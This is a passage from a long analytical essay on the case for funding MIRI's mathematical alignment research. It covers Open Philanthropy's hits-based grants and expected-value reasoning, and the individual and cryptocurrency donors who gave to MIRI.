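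By 2026 Christiano's forecast looked right. Ngo wrote that AI had come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new discovery about what intelligence is. But he thought Christiano had overlooked the possibility that developers might build a system without understanding intelligence, and that researchers might then use such an understanding to align it. This is the best remaining case for the premise, although so far it is only a hope. One early contributor to the field, credited with the main result of a well-known paper on cooperation between programs, commented on Ngo's retrospective that agent foundations had little connection to aligning the AI now in development and was "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

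A successful theory of alignment might also have helped developers build dangerous systems sooner. Soares thought such a theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that errors can't grow unnoticed, but doesn't make computers faster. Or it might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent machine learning. He found the second possibility quite plausible, and it was one of his reasons for keeping most new results private.

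### Whether they would arrive in time

When Soares and Fallenstein published the agenda, they treated smarter-than-human AI as probably decades away and accepted the risk that work begun so early would prove irrelevant. By 2018 Soares was calling haste "essential", and many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. He still thought it very possible to clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built such a system.

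The grounds for that estimate are hard to find. Soares believed that some confusions clear up only after others have, which would limit how much time a donor could save by paying for more researchers. One of MIRI's own examples suggests a long wait. Soares counted 46 years between Shannon's paper on chess and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

This premise is also tied to the previous one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. ("Transformative" means roughly as important as the industrial revolution.) AI that arrived so soon would probably resemble the machine learning of the day, which MIRI's theory fitted badly, and would leave little time to improve the fit. If it came later, through new ideas, MIRI would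 have more time and its theory would be more likely to apply. The case for funding the mathematics therefore depended mostly on AI progress being slow.

MIRI responded by reducing the amount of theory that had to come first. According to the agenda, researchers needed only enough theory to build a minimal system they could trust, which could then do much of the remaining work. MIRI also hoped that its newer, engineering-heavy programme would speed things up, and by 2018 it was spending less effort on explaining itself to outsiders. These were sensible responses to a shortage of time, but neither gave donors an estimate of how long the problem would take. Within a few years, MIRI's leaders had lost hope of finishing.

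### Whether a small group could find them

MIRI's research team had three members when Soares wrote *MIRI's Approach*. In his 2018 update, he presented small size as normal for this sort of work. He argued from history that new concepts regularly come from small communities, and that people often do early science alone or far from their colleagues. He suggested this is partly because people working this way don't have to keep translating half-formed ideas into language that others already use. He also complained that no AI publication would welcome a paper whose main result was that its writers were a little less confused.

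Dewey thought that if the research were very promising, more AI researchers would have advocated for it. Misunderstanding didn't seem to explain their lack of interest. Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside academics to review some of the papers, and they mostly described the questions and conclusions accurately. Other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI system accept correction, had attracted researchers elsewhere.

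Dewey supplied a counterexample himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. The same could have been true of the rest of MIRI's work. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he had no equivalent testimony that agent foundations was useful to AI.

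Soares's main examples of a small community were Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. But Faraday worked at the Royal Institution in London, Maxwell was a professor for much of his career, and both published their results for other scientists to test, so their example doesn't show that isolation helps. MIRI, by contrast, was becoming more secretive. Soares acknowledged the likely drawbacks, including that MIRI would get less useful criticism from outside and that donors would find it harder to decide whether the work deserved support.

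### The historical analogies

MIRI relied heavily on the history of science. Soares and Fallenstein said plainly that theory has sometimes come first and sometimes not, but they argued that it *should* come first when mistakes could be catastrophic.

Their main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must be a hoax. He was right, but he reasoned partly that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards to the best move. No computer can complete that search, but trees of possible moves became the basis of practical chess programs.

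The chess example shows that an impractical ideal can supply concepts that engineers need, but it is a poor guide to safety. The rules of chess already define winning, whereas MIRI was still trying to work out what a good outcome would be. Chess programmers could also let their programs lose thousands of games while they improved them. In a discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader argued that safety and capability had to develop together, because even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply was that having a real computer makes it easier to write a chess program, but that Shannon's theory was still a great advance on what Poe knew. Both points are correct, and together they favour doing some theory and some work with prototypes.

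Turing and Alonzo Church support MIRI's argument better than Andrey Kolmogorov or Faraday do, because in the 1930s they worked out what machines can compute before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Soares cited Kolmogorov as someone who gave a confused subject its foundations, but by Kolmogorov's time gamblers and insurers had used probability successfully for more than two centuries. Faraday developed his intuitions about electricity and magnetism through experiments, before Maxwell's equations existed, so his example gives donors good reason to fund experiments.

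The steam engine is the usual example of practice coming before theory. A reader of Ngo's retrospective pointed out that it came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that scientists needed working engines to measure. Another reader replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, and that Thomas Savery's earlier one drew on Denis Papin's work. But the second reader acknowledged that Black and Papin were experimenters. Their example supports basic research more than it supports mathematics about idealised cases.

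MIRI's most developed analogy is rocketry. Newton's laws came more than two centuries before spaceflight, and no one could have reached the Moon without them or something equivalent. But Newton could check his theory against accurate records of how the planets move. Beth and her colleagues, the fictional rocket researchers in MIRI's analogy, can at least observe the sky. In 2014 MIRI had no smarter-than-human machine to observe, so its researchers had to decide by argument whether they had idealised the right things.

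Theory was also only part of the work of reaching the Moon. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which contains an earlier version of the comparison, separates working out how to reach the destination from getting a rocket safely off the ground and choosing where to land. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* argues that many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory.

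Cryptography may be the closest parallel to MIRI's fears, because a code-breaker, like a very capable AI system, looks for whatever the designer overlooked. In cryptography, theory has sometimes come before working systems, but not always. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, before anyone had published a complete working system. But telegraph engineers had devised the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message, about 30 years before Shannon published a proof that it was unbreakable. Most ciphers in everyday use have had no such proof, and cryptographers adopted them because years of public attempts to break them had failed.

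Even a proof covers only what its assumptions describe. In the 1990s researchers showed that they could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them, a factor that the mathematics of the cipher did not include. Bird and Layzell's radio was the same kind of surprise. Neither a theorem about an idealised circuit nor a simulation would have predicted it unless someone had already thought to include radio waves.

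### Necessary, useful, or first in line for money

These examples make a good case that theory is useful, but donors could accept that without giving MIRI very much. MIRI made a stronger claim, which implies that theory is close to necessary. According to its agenda, developers might reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods, but they probably could not align the resulting system with human interests.

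Even that doesn't settle what to fund first, because necessary work may be impossible to finish in the time available, or other necessary work may be more underfunded. Soares himself wrote that working out how to build the right system is useless if nobody builds it, and that the world also had to stop competing developers from cutting corners, a problem MIRI left to others. The agenda's demand that understanding come before construction also depended on other people, since donors could help MIRI start early but couldn't make AI developers wait for it to finish.

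The case for funding mathematics first must show that the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else. MIRI's best argument of this kind is that it deliberately chose problems that few others were studying and that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve. This argument can hold even if theory isn't necessary. If thousands of people are making AI systems work and three are studying what a trustworthy one would be, funding a fourth may be worthwhile even if the chance of success is low.

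Dewey accepted much of this. He thought that other researchers and funders were likely to neglect the work, and that MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas much other safety research also needed a lot of his foundation's staff time. But he expected most of the value of his foundation's grants to come from drawing more people into the field, and few AI researchers found this research attractive. He wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. On this view, the field as a whole would spend a little on mathematics and more on other approaches. One small institute could still spend nearly everything on mathematics, provided its donors knew that other people were paying for the rest.

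## Why a sceptical foundation paid: the expected-value case

Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers doubted much of the argument for putting mathematics first, yet the foundation gave MIRI $14,606,250 in general support between 2016 and 2020. Funding research you expect to fail can be rational if success would be valuable enough and the money has no better use. It is less clear whether that reasoning explains these grants.

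### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director of Open Philanthropy, described its approach as "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes justify the whole portfolio. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder trying to maximise expected good has no reason to prefer the safe one.

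Karnofsky thought that philanthropy had worked this way before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill, both without clear grounds for expecting success. He acknowledged that such examples leave out donors whose gambles failed. But he thought the foundation and McCormick would have been on any short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields, so they were probably not just a lucky few among thousands.

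The foundation was therefore willing to give without strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement. One reason was that it favoured neglected problems, on which others were spending little. The first researchers to take up a problem can choose its most promising questions, so early money tends to achieve more. Good evidence is also expensive to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded.

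But other funders may have neglected an idea because it is bad. Karnofsky's safeguard against this was deep knowledge of the field, held by the foundation or by someone it trusted. In his ideal case, a well-informed staff member was very excited about a grant to someone whose unusual approach few others appreciated. MIRI had an unusual approach that few people appreciated, but the staff members who had studied its mathematics were not very excited about it.

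Karnofsky had also changed his mind about what the experts' silence meant. In 2012, when he wrote a long critique of MIRI, he took its lack of impressive endorsements as a sign that computer scientists knew of strong counterarguments. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. AI researchers were mostly uninterested in the risks MIRI discussed, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. That is a good reason to ignore their silence about the danger, but a weaker reason to ignore their opinion of MIRI's theorems, which some of them could judge.

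Funders may also have reason to back varied approaches, even when some look worse than others. Suppose a funder has already paid for a project with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. A second project that depends on the same assumptions, and would fail whenever the first did, adds nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds. A different project with only a 3 per cent chance, whose success doesn't depend on the first, raises that chance from 10 to 12.7 per cent. So a funder might sensibly give to MIRI while thinking it less promising than everything else the funder supported in the field.

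### A simple model

The expected value of a grant for mathematical theory can be written as

expected value = *R* × *S* × *V*

*R* is the chance that the theory is relevant to the AI systems people eventually build. *S* is the chance that, if the theory is relevant, it is finished in time only because of the grant. *V* is the value of success.

An expected-value estimate is useful to a funder only when compared with other uses of the money, including saving it. Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) discussed how to decide how good a grant should be to get funded.

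The numbers in this example are invented. Success is worth 1,000 units, and the funder can spend the same sum on either mathematical theory or safety research that uses current machine learning.

| | AI comes soon, through deep learning | AI comes later, through new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theory is relevant (*R*) | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that the grant makes it succeed in time (*S*) | 2% | 10% |
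| Value of success (*V*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected value of theory** | **1** | **25** |
| **Expected value of machine-learning safety research** | **20** | **10** |

A funder who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will come soon should value the theory at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 25 = 22.6 units and the machine-learning research at 11. At an 80 per cent chance, the theory is worth 5.8 units and the machine-learning research 18. The two are worth the same at about 44 per cent. Two funders who agreed about the quality of MIRI's mathematics could therefore disagree about funding it just because one expected powerful AI sooner.

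The result is sensitive to these estimates, though. If AI is a long way off, later donors will have time to pay for both kinds of research, which makes a grant today less important. Halving both values in the right-hand column to reflect this moves the switching point from 44 to 28 per cent. Nobody in 2016 could have told the 10 per cent chance in that column from a 4 per cent one, and at 4 per cent the theory has the lower expected value whenever there is any chance that AI will come soon.

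In May 2016 Karnofsky set out the foundation's view on timing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, but thought it might easily be more than a century away. He said the foundation would still care about the risks if the 20-year chance were negligible, but would give them lower priority.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky also wrote in 2016, much of the case for taking seriously the possibility of advanced AI within 20 years came from rapid progress in deep learning. Karnofsky thought that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, might be enough to produce it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, his main advisers on the question, also advised the foundation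 on MIRI's research. They thought MIRI's theory was least likely to help in a scenario close to the one that made AI risk urgent for the foundation, which made MIRI an awkward fit. Funding MIRI made more sense as a hedge in case progress was slower.

### When the prize is enormous

An obvious objection to this reasoning is that a large enough prize would justify anything. If success means saving humanity, *V* is so large that a donation with even a tiny chance of success seems to be worth more than a donation to any ordinary charity. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises something astronomically good in return. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can keep making it bigger until the expected value of handing over the wallet is greater than the value of keeping it.

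Most of the MIRI supporters Karnofsky came across in his early years as a charity evaluator seemed to him to argue that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He rejected this argument, and for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with them. But he later pointed out that the term "Pascal's Mugging" came from MIRI, which had consistently opposed such arguments.

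One good reply is that rival projects often have the same goal. In the example, both kinds of research aim at safe AI, so making success a million times more valuable would multiply both totals by a million and leave the switching point at 44 per cent. The value of success is therefore no reason to choose MIRI over another AI safety group. It can still be a reason to choose AI safety over malaria nets, and it mattered a great deal to Open Philanthropy in that comparison. Karnofsky wrote that the stakes more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years".

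Another reply is that the chances were not minuscule. But neither Karnofsky's 10 per cent nor Dewey's was the chance that a particular grant would prevent a disaster. Karnofsky's was the chance that transformative AI would arrive, and Dewey's was the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help. A single grant to a small institute might improve humanity's prospects by one part in many thousands, or less. That is still far more likely than the stranger's promise coming true, and people often pay to guard against unlikely disasters. But nobody can estimate a chance that small with any confidence.

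That uncertainty is itself a reason for caution, because a funder who picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. The foundation seems to have understood this. Before it became Open Philanthropy, when it was a project called GiveWell Labs, its staff warned against "overthinking the upside" of a grant. In 2016 Karnofsky still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. Coefficient Giving's current policy, the undated *Hits-Based Giving*, goes further. The foundation suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work, even when a riskier project has a higher estimated value.

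These replies make the reasoning defensible, but they don't determine how much a funder should give. A funder who accepted all of them could reasonably have given MIRI either nothing or a million dollars in 2016.

### The first grant

Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for making its first grant to MIRI anywhere between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The top figure, which it would probably have committed to for two years, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and allowed it to hire four to six more full-time researchers. The foundation decided against that amount mainly because it doubted the value of agent foundations research. It gave $500,000 for one year, "despite our strong reservations", with a strong chance of renewal.

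It gave several reasons for paying anything at all:

- **It might be wrong about the research.** MIRI had worked on the problem for many years while few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the results. Paul Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the foundation's other technical advisers, was also the most optimistic of them about MIRI.
- **The field needed more researchers and more kinds of research.** MIRI was unusually pessimistic about the difficulty of making AI safe, and the foundation thought it healthy for some people to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong.
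- **The research might improve.** MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, most of its researchers were fairly new, and some were starting work closer to machine learning.
- **MIRI had described the alignment problem early.** The foundation knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the subject from as early as 2001. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of this.
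- **MIRI had given up a lot of time.** Senior staff had spent many hours helping the foundation to review their work. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, made "participation grants" to charities that took part in its reviews, and MIRI had put in several times the usual effort. The foundation also expected to ask for much more of its time.

It helped that MIRI was ready to use the money straight away, and that the foundation thought MIRI shared its values.

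Only the first three reasons fit the model easily. Doubt about its own judgement should have made the foundation less willing to set *R* or *S* close to zero, and the prospect of better research made it worth funding MIRI long enough to find out. Recognition for work done in 2001 and thanks for help with a review are about the past. They might still bring future benefits, since an organisation that was right early may be right again, and people are more likely to help a funder that treats them fairly. But neither shows that another theorem would be useful. When the foundation compared the grant to what it expected to give higher-end academic researchers, it said it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs and was counting MIRI's other contributions too.

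The foundation also thought MIRI could do harm. It believed MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. Such harm has to be subtracted from the expected value, which the simple formula doesn't do.

### Grant size as a signal

Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 partly because it wanted an amount that would "most accurately signal" to other people that it saw substantial value in MIRI, but not enough to justify meeting all of MIRI's needs.

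Other donors can't easily judge a proof about logical uncertainty, so they may rely on a large foundation's judgement when it makes a grant. AI researchers may also take the grant as a guide to the kind of safety work the foundation admires. A large grant can therefore draw money and attention to the research beyond what the grant itself provides, and some of that influence is a drawback if the foundation doubts the research.

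But the size of a grant conveys a mixed opinion poorly. The foundation had deliberately chosen a moderate sum, yet it was MIRI's largest grant so far and its second-largest contribution of any kind (MIRI, 2016). MIRI's announcement told supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the outside reviews were generally negative, but a donor who read only the headline would have learned just that a careful foundation had given MIRI half a million dollars. The announcement also said the money was for the questions in MIRI's two research agendas, although much of the foundation's case concerned other things.

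By 2017 the worry had eased, because the foundation had made several more grants in AI safety and a large one to MIRI would stand out less. Some of it remained in 2019, when the foundation admitted that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated organisations like MIRI more deeply than it had.

### How the grants grew

The four grants for general support were:

| Year | Amount | Period | Average per year | How the foundation chose the amount |
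|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 | To signal a mixed opinion |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1,250,000 | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1,326,250 | By averaging a committee's votes, with a later addition |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3,851,875 | By averaging a committee's votes |

The total of $14,606,250 leaves out money for particular projects, such as $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for work on AI safety. The periods overlapped, so at times MIRI was receiving more per year than any one row shows.

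In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected and more than doubled the yearly amount. The two main reasons it gave were the reduced worry about signalling and a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it no longer needed them to think that MIRI's research was probably valuable. It now relied on the claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety, and it thought the review had made that claim much more secure.

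The yearly amount was only $250,000 below the figure the foundation had declined the year before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the foundation usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding. This limit encourages other donors to contribute and helps the organisation stay independent. It also meant that if MIRI raised and spent more money from other donors, the foundation could give more, even if it thought no better of MIRI's research.

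A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers determined the 2019 and 2020 amounts. The foundation had set it up to decide how much to give some of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from each organisation and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some of it, and the foundation averaged the proposals.

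Averaging gives enthusiasts more influence than a majority vote would. Suppose four members would give an organisation $1 million and the fifth would give it $11 million. A majority would settle on $1 million, but the average is $3 million. This suits hits-based giving, since the lone enthusiast may have spotted a hit. The foundation said it chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. But averaging fits less well with Karnofsky's advice in 2016 to keep the number of decision-makers small. The average can also be a sum that no member would have chosen, which makes the reasons for it hard to explain to others.

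The first award under this system was $2,112,500, which MIRI (2019) announced as part of the committee's first round. The foundation added $540,000 that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says that the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. In 2020, the foundation used almost the same words to explain a grant worth nearly three times as much per year.

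Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole of the 2020 grant, although MIRI's announcement originally credited $1.46 million of it to a partnership between the foundation and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only the remaining $6,243,750. In an update to Karnofsky (2019), *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, the foundation said that it had dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges and had never received any money from him. MIRI corrected its announcement.

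### Whether the rising grants fit the model

The 2017 increase fits this reasoning fairly well. When the hoped-for value comes from an unlikely success, a funder can stay doubtful overall and still have good reason to give more, because raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the expected value while failure remains almost certain. The review was evidence that MIRI could do good technical work, which bears mainly on *S*. It was weaker evidence that future AI systems would resemble anything in the theory, and the foundation had doubted the work's relevance at least as seriously as its quality. The foundation seems to have known that a single favourable review was weak support. It said it would not generally make such a large grant to a lab for that reason alone, and that the review mattered because of everything else it already liked about MIRI.

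The 2020 grant is harder to explain. If the pros and cons had hardly changed, the foundation must have had another reason to give more. MIRI had grown, so it could use more money. The committee may have had a larger budget, or its members may have thought the alternatives were getting worse. Any of these could justify a larger grant without a better opinion of the research. The foundation didn't say which mattered, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase came from comparing expected values or just from the growth of the organisations involved.

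The comparison had also changed. In 2016 the foundation compared agent foundations with other technical research it might support. The committee later divided its budget among large effective altruism organisations, whose work ranged well beyond AI. MIRI could compare well with them even if its research agenda was no better than a machine-learning laboratory's.

The larger grants were general support, and by then MIRI's main focus was elsewhere, so they don't show that the foundation had become less sceptical of the mathematics. It could have kept all its doubts about agent foundations and still thought MIRI as a whole deserved more money. The 2020 grant also weakened one of the foundation's earlier safeguards. The foundation usually preferred to provide no more than half of MIRI's expected budget, and this grant was large enough to take its share above that.

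A hits-based funder expects most of its bets to fail, so MIRI's later change of direction can't settle whether the bet on it was reasonable. The fairer test is how the funder's grants turned out as a whole. Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of this in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to get it done. Coefficient Giving now counts among its hits its support from 2017 for David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on designing proteins. Baker's project looked risky too, but he was already a leader in his field, and protein designs can be tested in a laboratory.

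The foundation has since tightened its rules. It still funds work that may well fail and doesn't require strong evidence beforehand, but it tries to support only people with clear goals and "legible outputs". If its staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project.

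## Individual and community donors: giving on trust

Open Philanthropy supplied about a quarter of the $59 million that MIRI received from 2013 to 2024. The rest came from wealthy individuals, smaller funds, and hundreds of people a year who mostly gave far less. Hardly any of these donors could have asked eight academics to review MIRI's papers, as Open Philanthropy did. Most trusted MIRI's staff to know what to do with the money.

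### Who gave

Brian and Sabine Atkins were among the first backers of the organisation they founded with Yudkowsky, but MIRI's public list of donors includes no amount for them. The largest early donor on the list is the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, Thiel seems to have stopped giving in this area after 2015, just before Open Philanthropy's grants began.

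The table shows the main gifts up to 2021, with a running total where MIRI or others publish only that.

| Donor | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | Until about 2015 | $1,627,000 in all |
| Jaan Tallinn | Total at October 2025 | $1,085,447 |
| Jed McCaleb, creator of the Ripple payment system | 2013 | About $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | From 2015; total at October 2025 | $250,252 |
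| Blake Borgeson, a computational biologist | 2016 | $300,000 |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | May 2017 | About $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | December 2017 | About $764,000 |
| Christian Calderon | December 2017 | $367,575 |
| Three professional poker players | December 2017 | About $300,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | $200,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Total at July 2022 | Nearly $900,000 |
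| EA Funds, which pools smaller donations | Total at July 2022 | Over $670,000 |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | 2021 | $15,592,829 |
| Vitalik Buterin | May 2021 | $4,378,159 |

The totals for SFF and EA Funds come from the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry, and almost everything else comes from MIRI itself. MIRI's records are not always consistent. Its *Fundraising success* (2018) and *2017 in review* (2018) differ by $1,000 on Buterin's first large gift and by about $4,000 on the poker players' contribution. A bigger inconsistency is whether the anonymous investor who gave in 2021 had also given the $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI said so when it announced the 2021 gift, but its transparency page lists two different people, one who gave in 2017 and another who gave in 2018 and 2021.

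Cryptocurrency mattered to MIRI well before the boom of 2017. McCaleb's gift of XRP made up a third of MIRI's contributions for 2013, and CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* described it as the largest single contribution MIRI had ever received. The two large gifts in 2021 came to almost $20 million, about a third of everything MIRI received in the twelve years to 2024.

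The FLI money was unusual because it paid for particular research projects. FLI is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Its 2015 grants programme drew on $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and Soares (2015) told donors that MIRI researchers had received money from four of the grants. The table also represents fewer independent judgements than its length suggests, because Tallinn's views influenced several of the entries. He helped to found FLI and pays for most of SFF's grants.

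### Small donors and the yearly appeal

MIRI had 745 contributors in 2017, and nearly half of them gave during its December fundraiser. Its largest public fundraisers before 2020 were these:

| Fundraiser | Donors | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 263 | $631,957 |
| 2016 | 247 | $589,316 |
| December 2017 | 358 | $2,504,625 |
| 2018 | 348 | $951,817 |
| 2019 | At least 259 | $601,120 |

The amount raised each year varied much more than the number of donors, because it depended heavily on a few large gifts. In December 2017, nearly two-thirds of the total came from five gifts, made by Buterin, Calderon, the poker players, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a donor named Marius van Voorden. The 75 people who gave between $500 and $5,000 contributed a total of $113,556.

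The smaller donors were very committed, though. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) describes supporters setting alarms for a Facebook matching event that began at five in the morning on the American east coast. The $7 million matching pool ran out within 16 seconds, but by then eleven donors had made 20 donations to MIRI. In another event that year, the size of the match depended heavily on how many people gave. MIRI's supporters made 64 qualifying donations, the runner-up's made 22, and MIRI received more than 91 per cent of the matching funds. That campaign brought MIRI only about $31,000 in total, but it shows that its supporters paid attention and acted together.

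Some donors knew the research from working at MIRI. Its list of people who have given $5,000 or more includes Soares ($33,230) and several people who have been on its research staff, such as Buck Shlegeris ($72,684). They could judge the research far better than outsiders could, but they were also the most likely to believe in it already.

### The reasons donors gave

The largest gifts often came with the least public explanation. MIRI mentioned Borgeson's $300,000 gift in one sentence and gave no reason for it. Borgeson, who had co-founded the drug company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, later joined MIRI's board and helped it recruit. The announcement of the 2021 gifts quotes neither donor. Buterin's gift surprised MIRI and was one of several he made at about the same time. Readers in a forum discussion, *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell*, counted much larger gifts to an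 anti-ageing charity and to Covid relief in India. His gift to MIRI is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of its mathematics.

Several smaller donors set out their reasons in public. The fullest account is *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), by the Oxford mathematician Cotton-Barratt. He had never given to MIRI before, and his opinion of its approach had barely changed, but its circumstances had. Other groups were now building a field of AI safety with ties to mainstream research, and he thought they were short of people more than money. MIRI had people it wanted to hire and had just fallen about $160,000 short of its $750,000 autumn fundraising target (MIRI, *Post-fundraiser update*, 2016). Cotton-Barratt guessed, without much confidence, that this strengthened the case for sending MIRI money rather than researchers by a factor of five to 20.

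He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was the right one, and he wanted people to pursue several. He had talked to MIRI's researchers over about three years and had not always understood the intuitions behind their choices. He counted that against them, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had also seen them repeatedly fail to explain a point and then succeed more than a year later. He had once thought decision theory was more or less irrelevant to AI safety but had come to see ways it could matter, which was evidence that MIRI's researchers could be right about something important before they could explain why.

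Cotton-Barratt had tested their judgement himself, which is a good and rare reason for trust. But his test could show only whether they could persuade a sympathetic mathematician, not whether decision theory would make an AI system safer.

Other donors had reasons that were less about the research. Bayesian Investor Blog (2016) explained a modest gift, the writer's first since 2009, partly as a reward for avoiding alarmist marketing. The writer argued that when donors rush to charities that claim to be fighting powerful enemies, other charities are tempted to market themselves with alarm, and that AI risk organisations had recently resisted this temptation. The writer gave "in spite of the uncertainty over the value of their efforts". This reason for giving holds only while an organisation maintains that restraint, and MIRI now describes its main work as raising an alarm.

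Larks, the pseudonymous writer of a yearly review of AI safety charities, described MIRI in 2017 as a "long-shot bet" that its view of the situation was right. If that view was right, Larks thought, MIRI was "basically irreplaceable". This is close to the expected-value reasoning that Open Philanthropy used, and it requires little trust in anyone. But Larks had also given to MIRI for many years, and stopped because of the secrecy that MIRI announced in 2018.

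### Two kinds of donor

Trust-based giving means backing people's judgement instead of paying for a specified product. It differs from hits-based giving, which is about how much risk of failure a funder will accept. A funder can back a precisely described experiment that will probably fail, or give full discretion to someone whose work is safe and routine. General support makes trust-based giving possible, but a funder can also give general support after a long investigation, as Open Philanthropy did.

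In December 2025, after it had turned to policy, MIRI appealed for $6 million. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum responded by asking for a list of its outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader thought that withholding most research might be reasonable for an organisation funded by large private gifts, but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

Duncan Sabien, who replied as a MIRI employee, thought people made too much of the secrecy. MIRI did publish some of its outputs and budgets, but he said it was really asking for money only from donors who are happy to fund a series of unusual experiments, knowing that most will come to nothing and hoping that one will be a great success. He thought donors who want to buy something known in advance should send MIRI less, because it had never offered that and did not intend to.

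In 2015 Soares published a list of what MIRI would do at each level of funding. For $250,000 it would add one to three researchers beyond those it had already arranged to hire, for $500,000 it would grow to ten core researchers over the year, and for $6 million it would start a second team on a different approach. He also told donors what the existing team of three had produced in a year, including five papers at four conferences. He did not specify any result that the extra researchers would reach, so donors knew how much the hiring would cost but had to trust the researchers about what they would find.

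The forum reader wasn't satisfied with Sabien's answer. The reader asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time. The reader pointed out that other charities changed their plans just as freely and still answered such questions to win over donors who cared about effectiveness.

Sabien answered with the personal opinion that agent foundations had been a "slam dunk" for its time, because the team had done a lot of good research and its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Sabien also thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing, and that staff estimates of a project's chance of working seemed about right. But Sabien couldn't use past projects to help an outsider judge future ones, because MIRI meant to try things it had never tried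 before.

### For and against giving on trust

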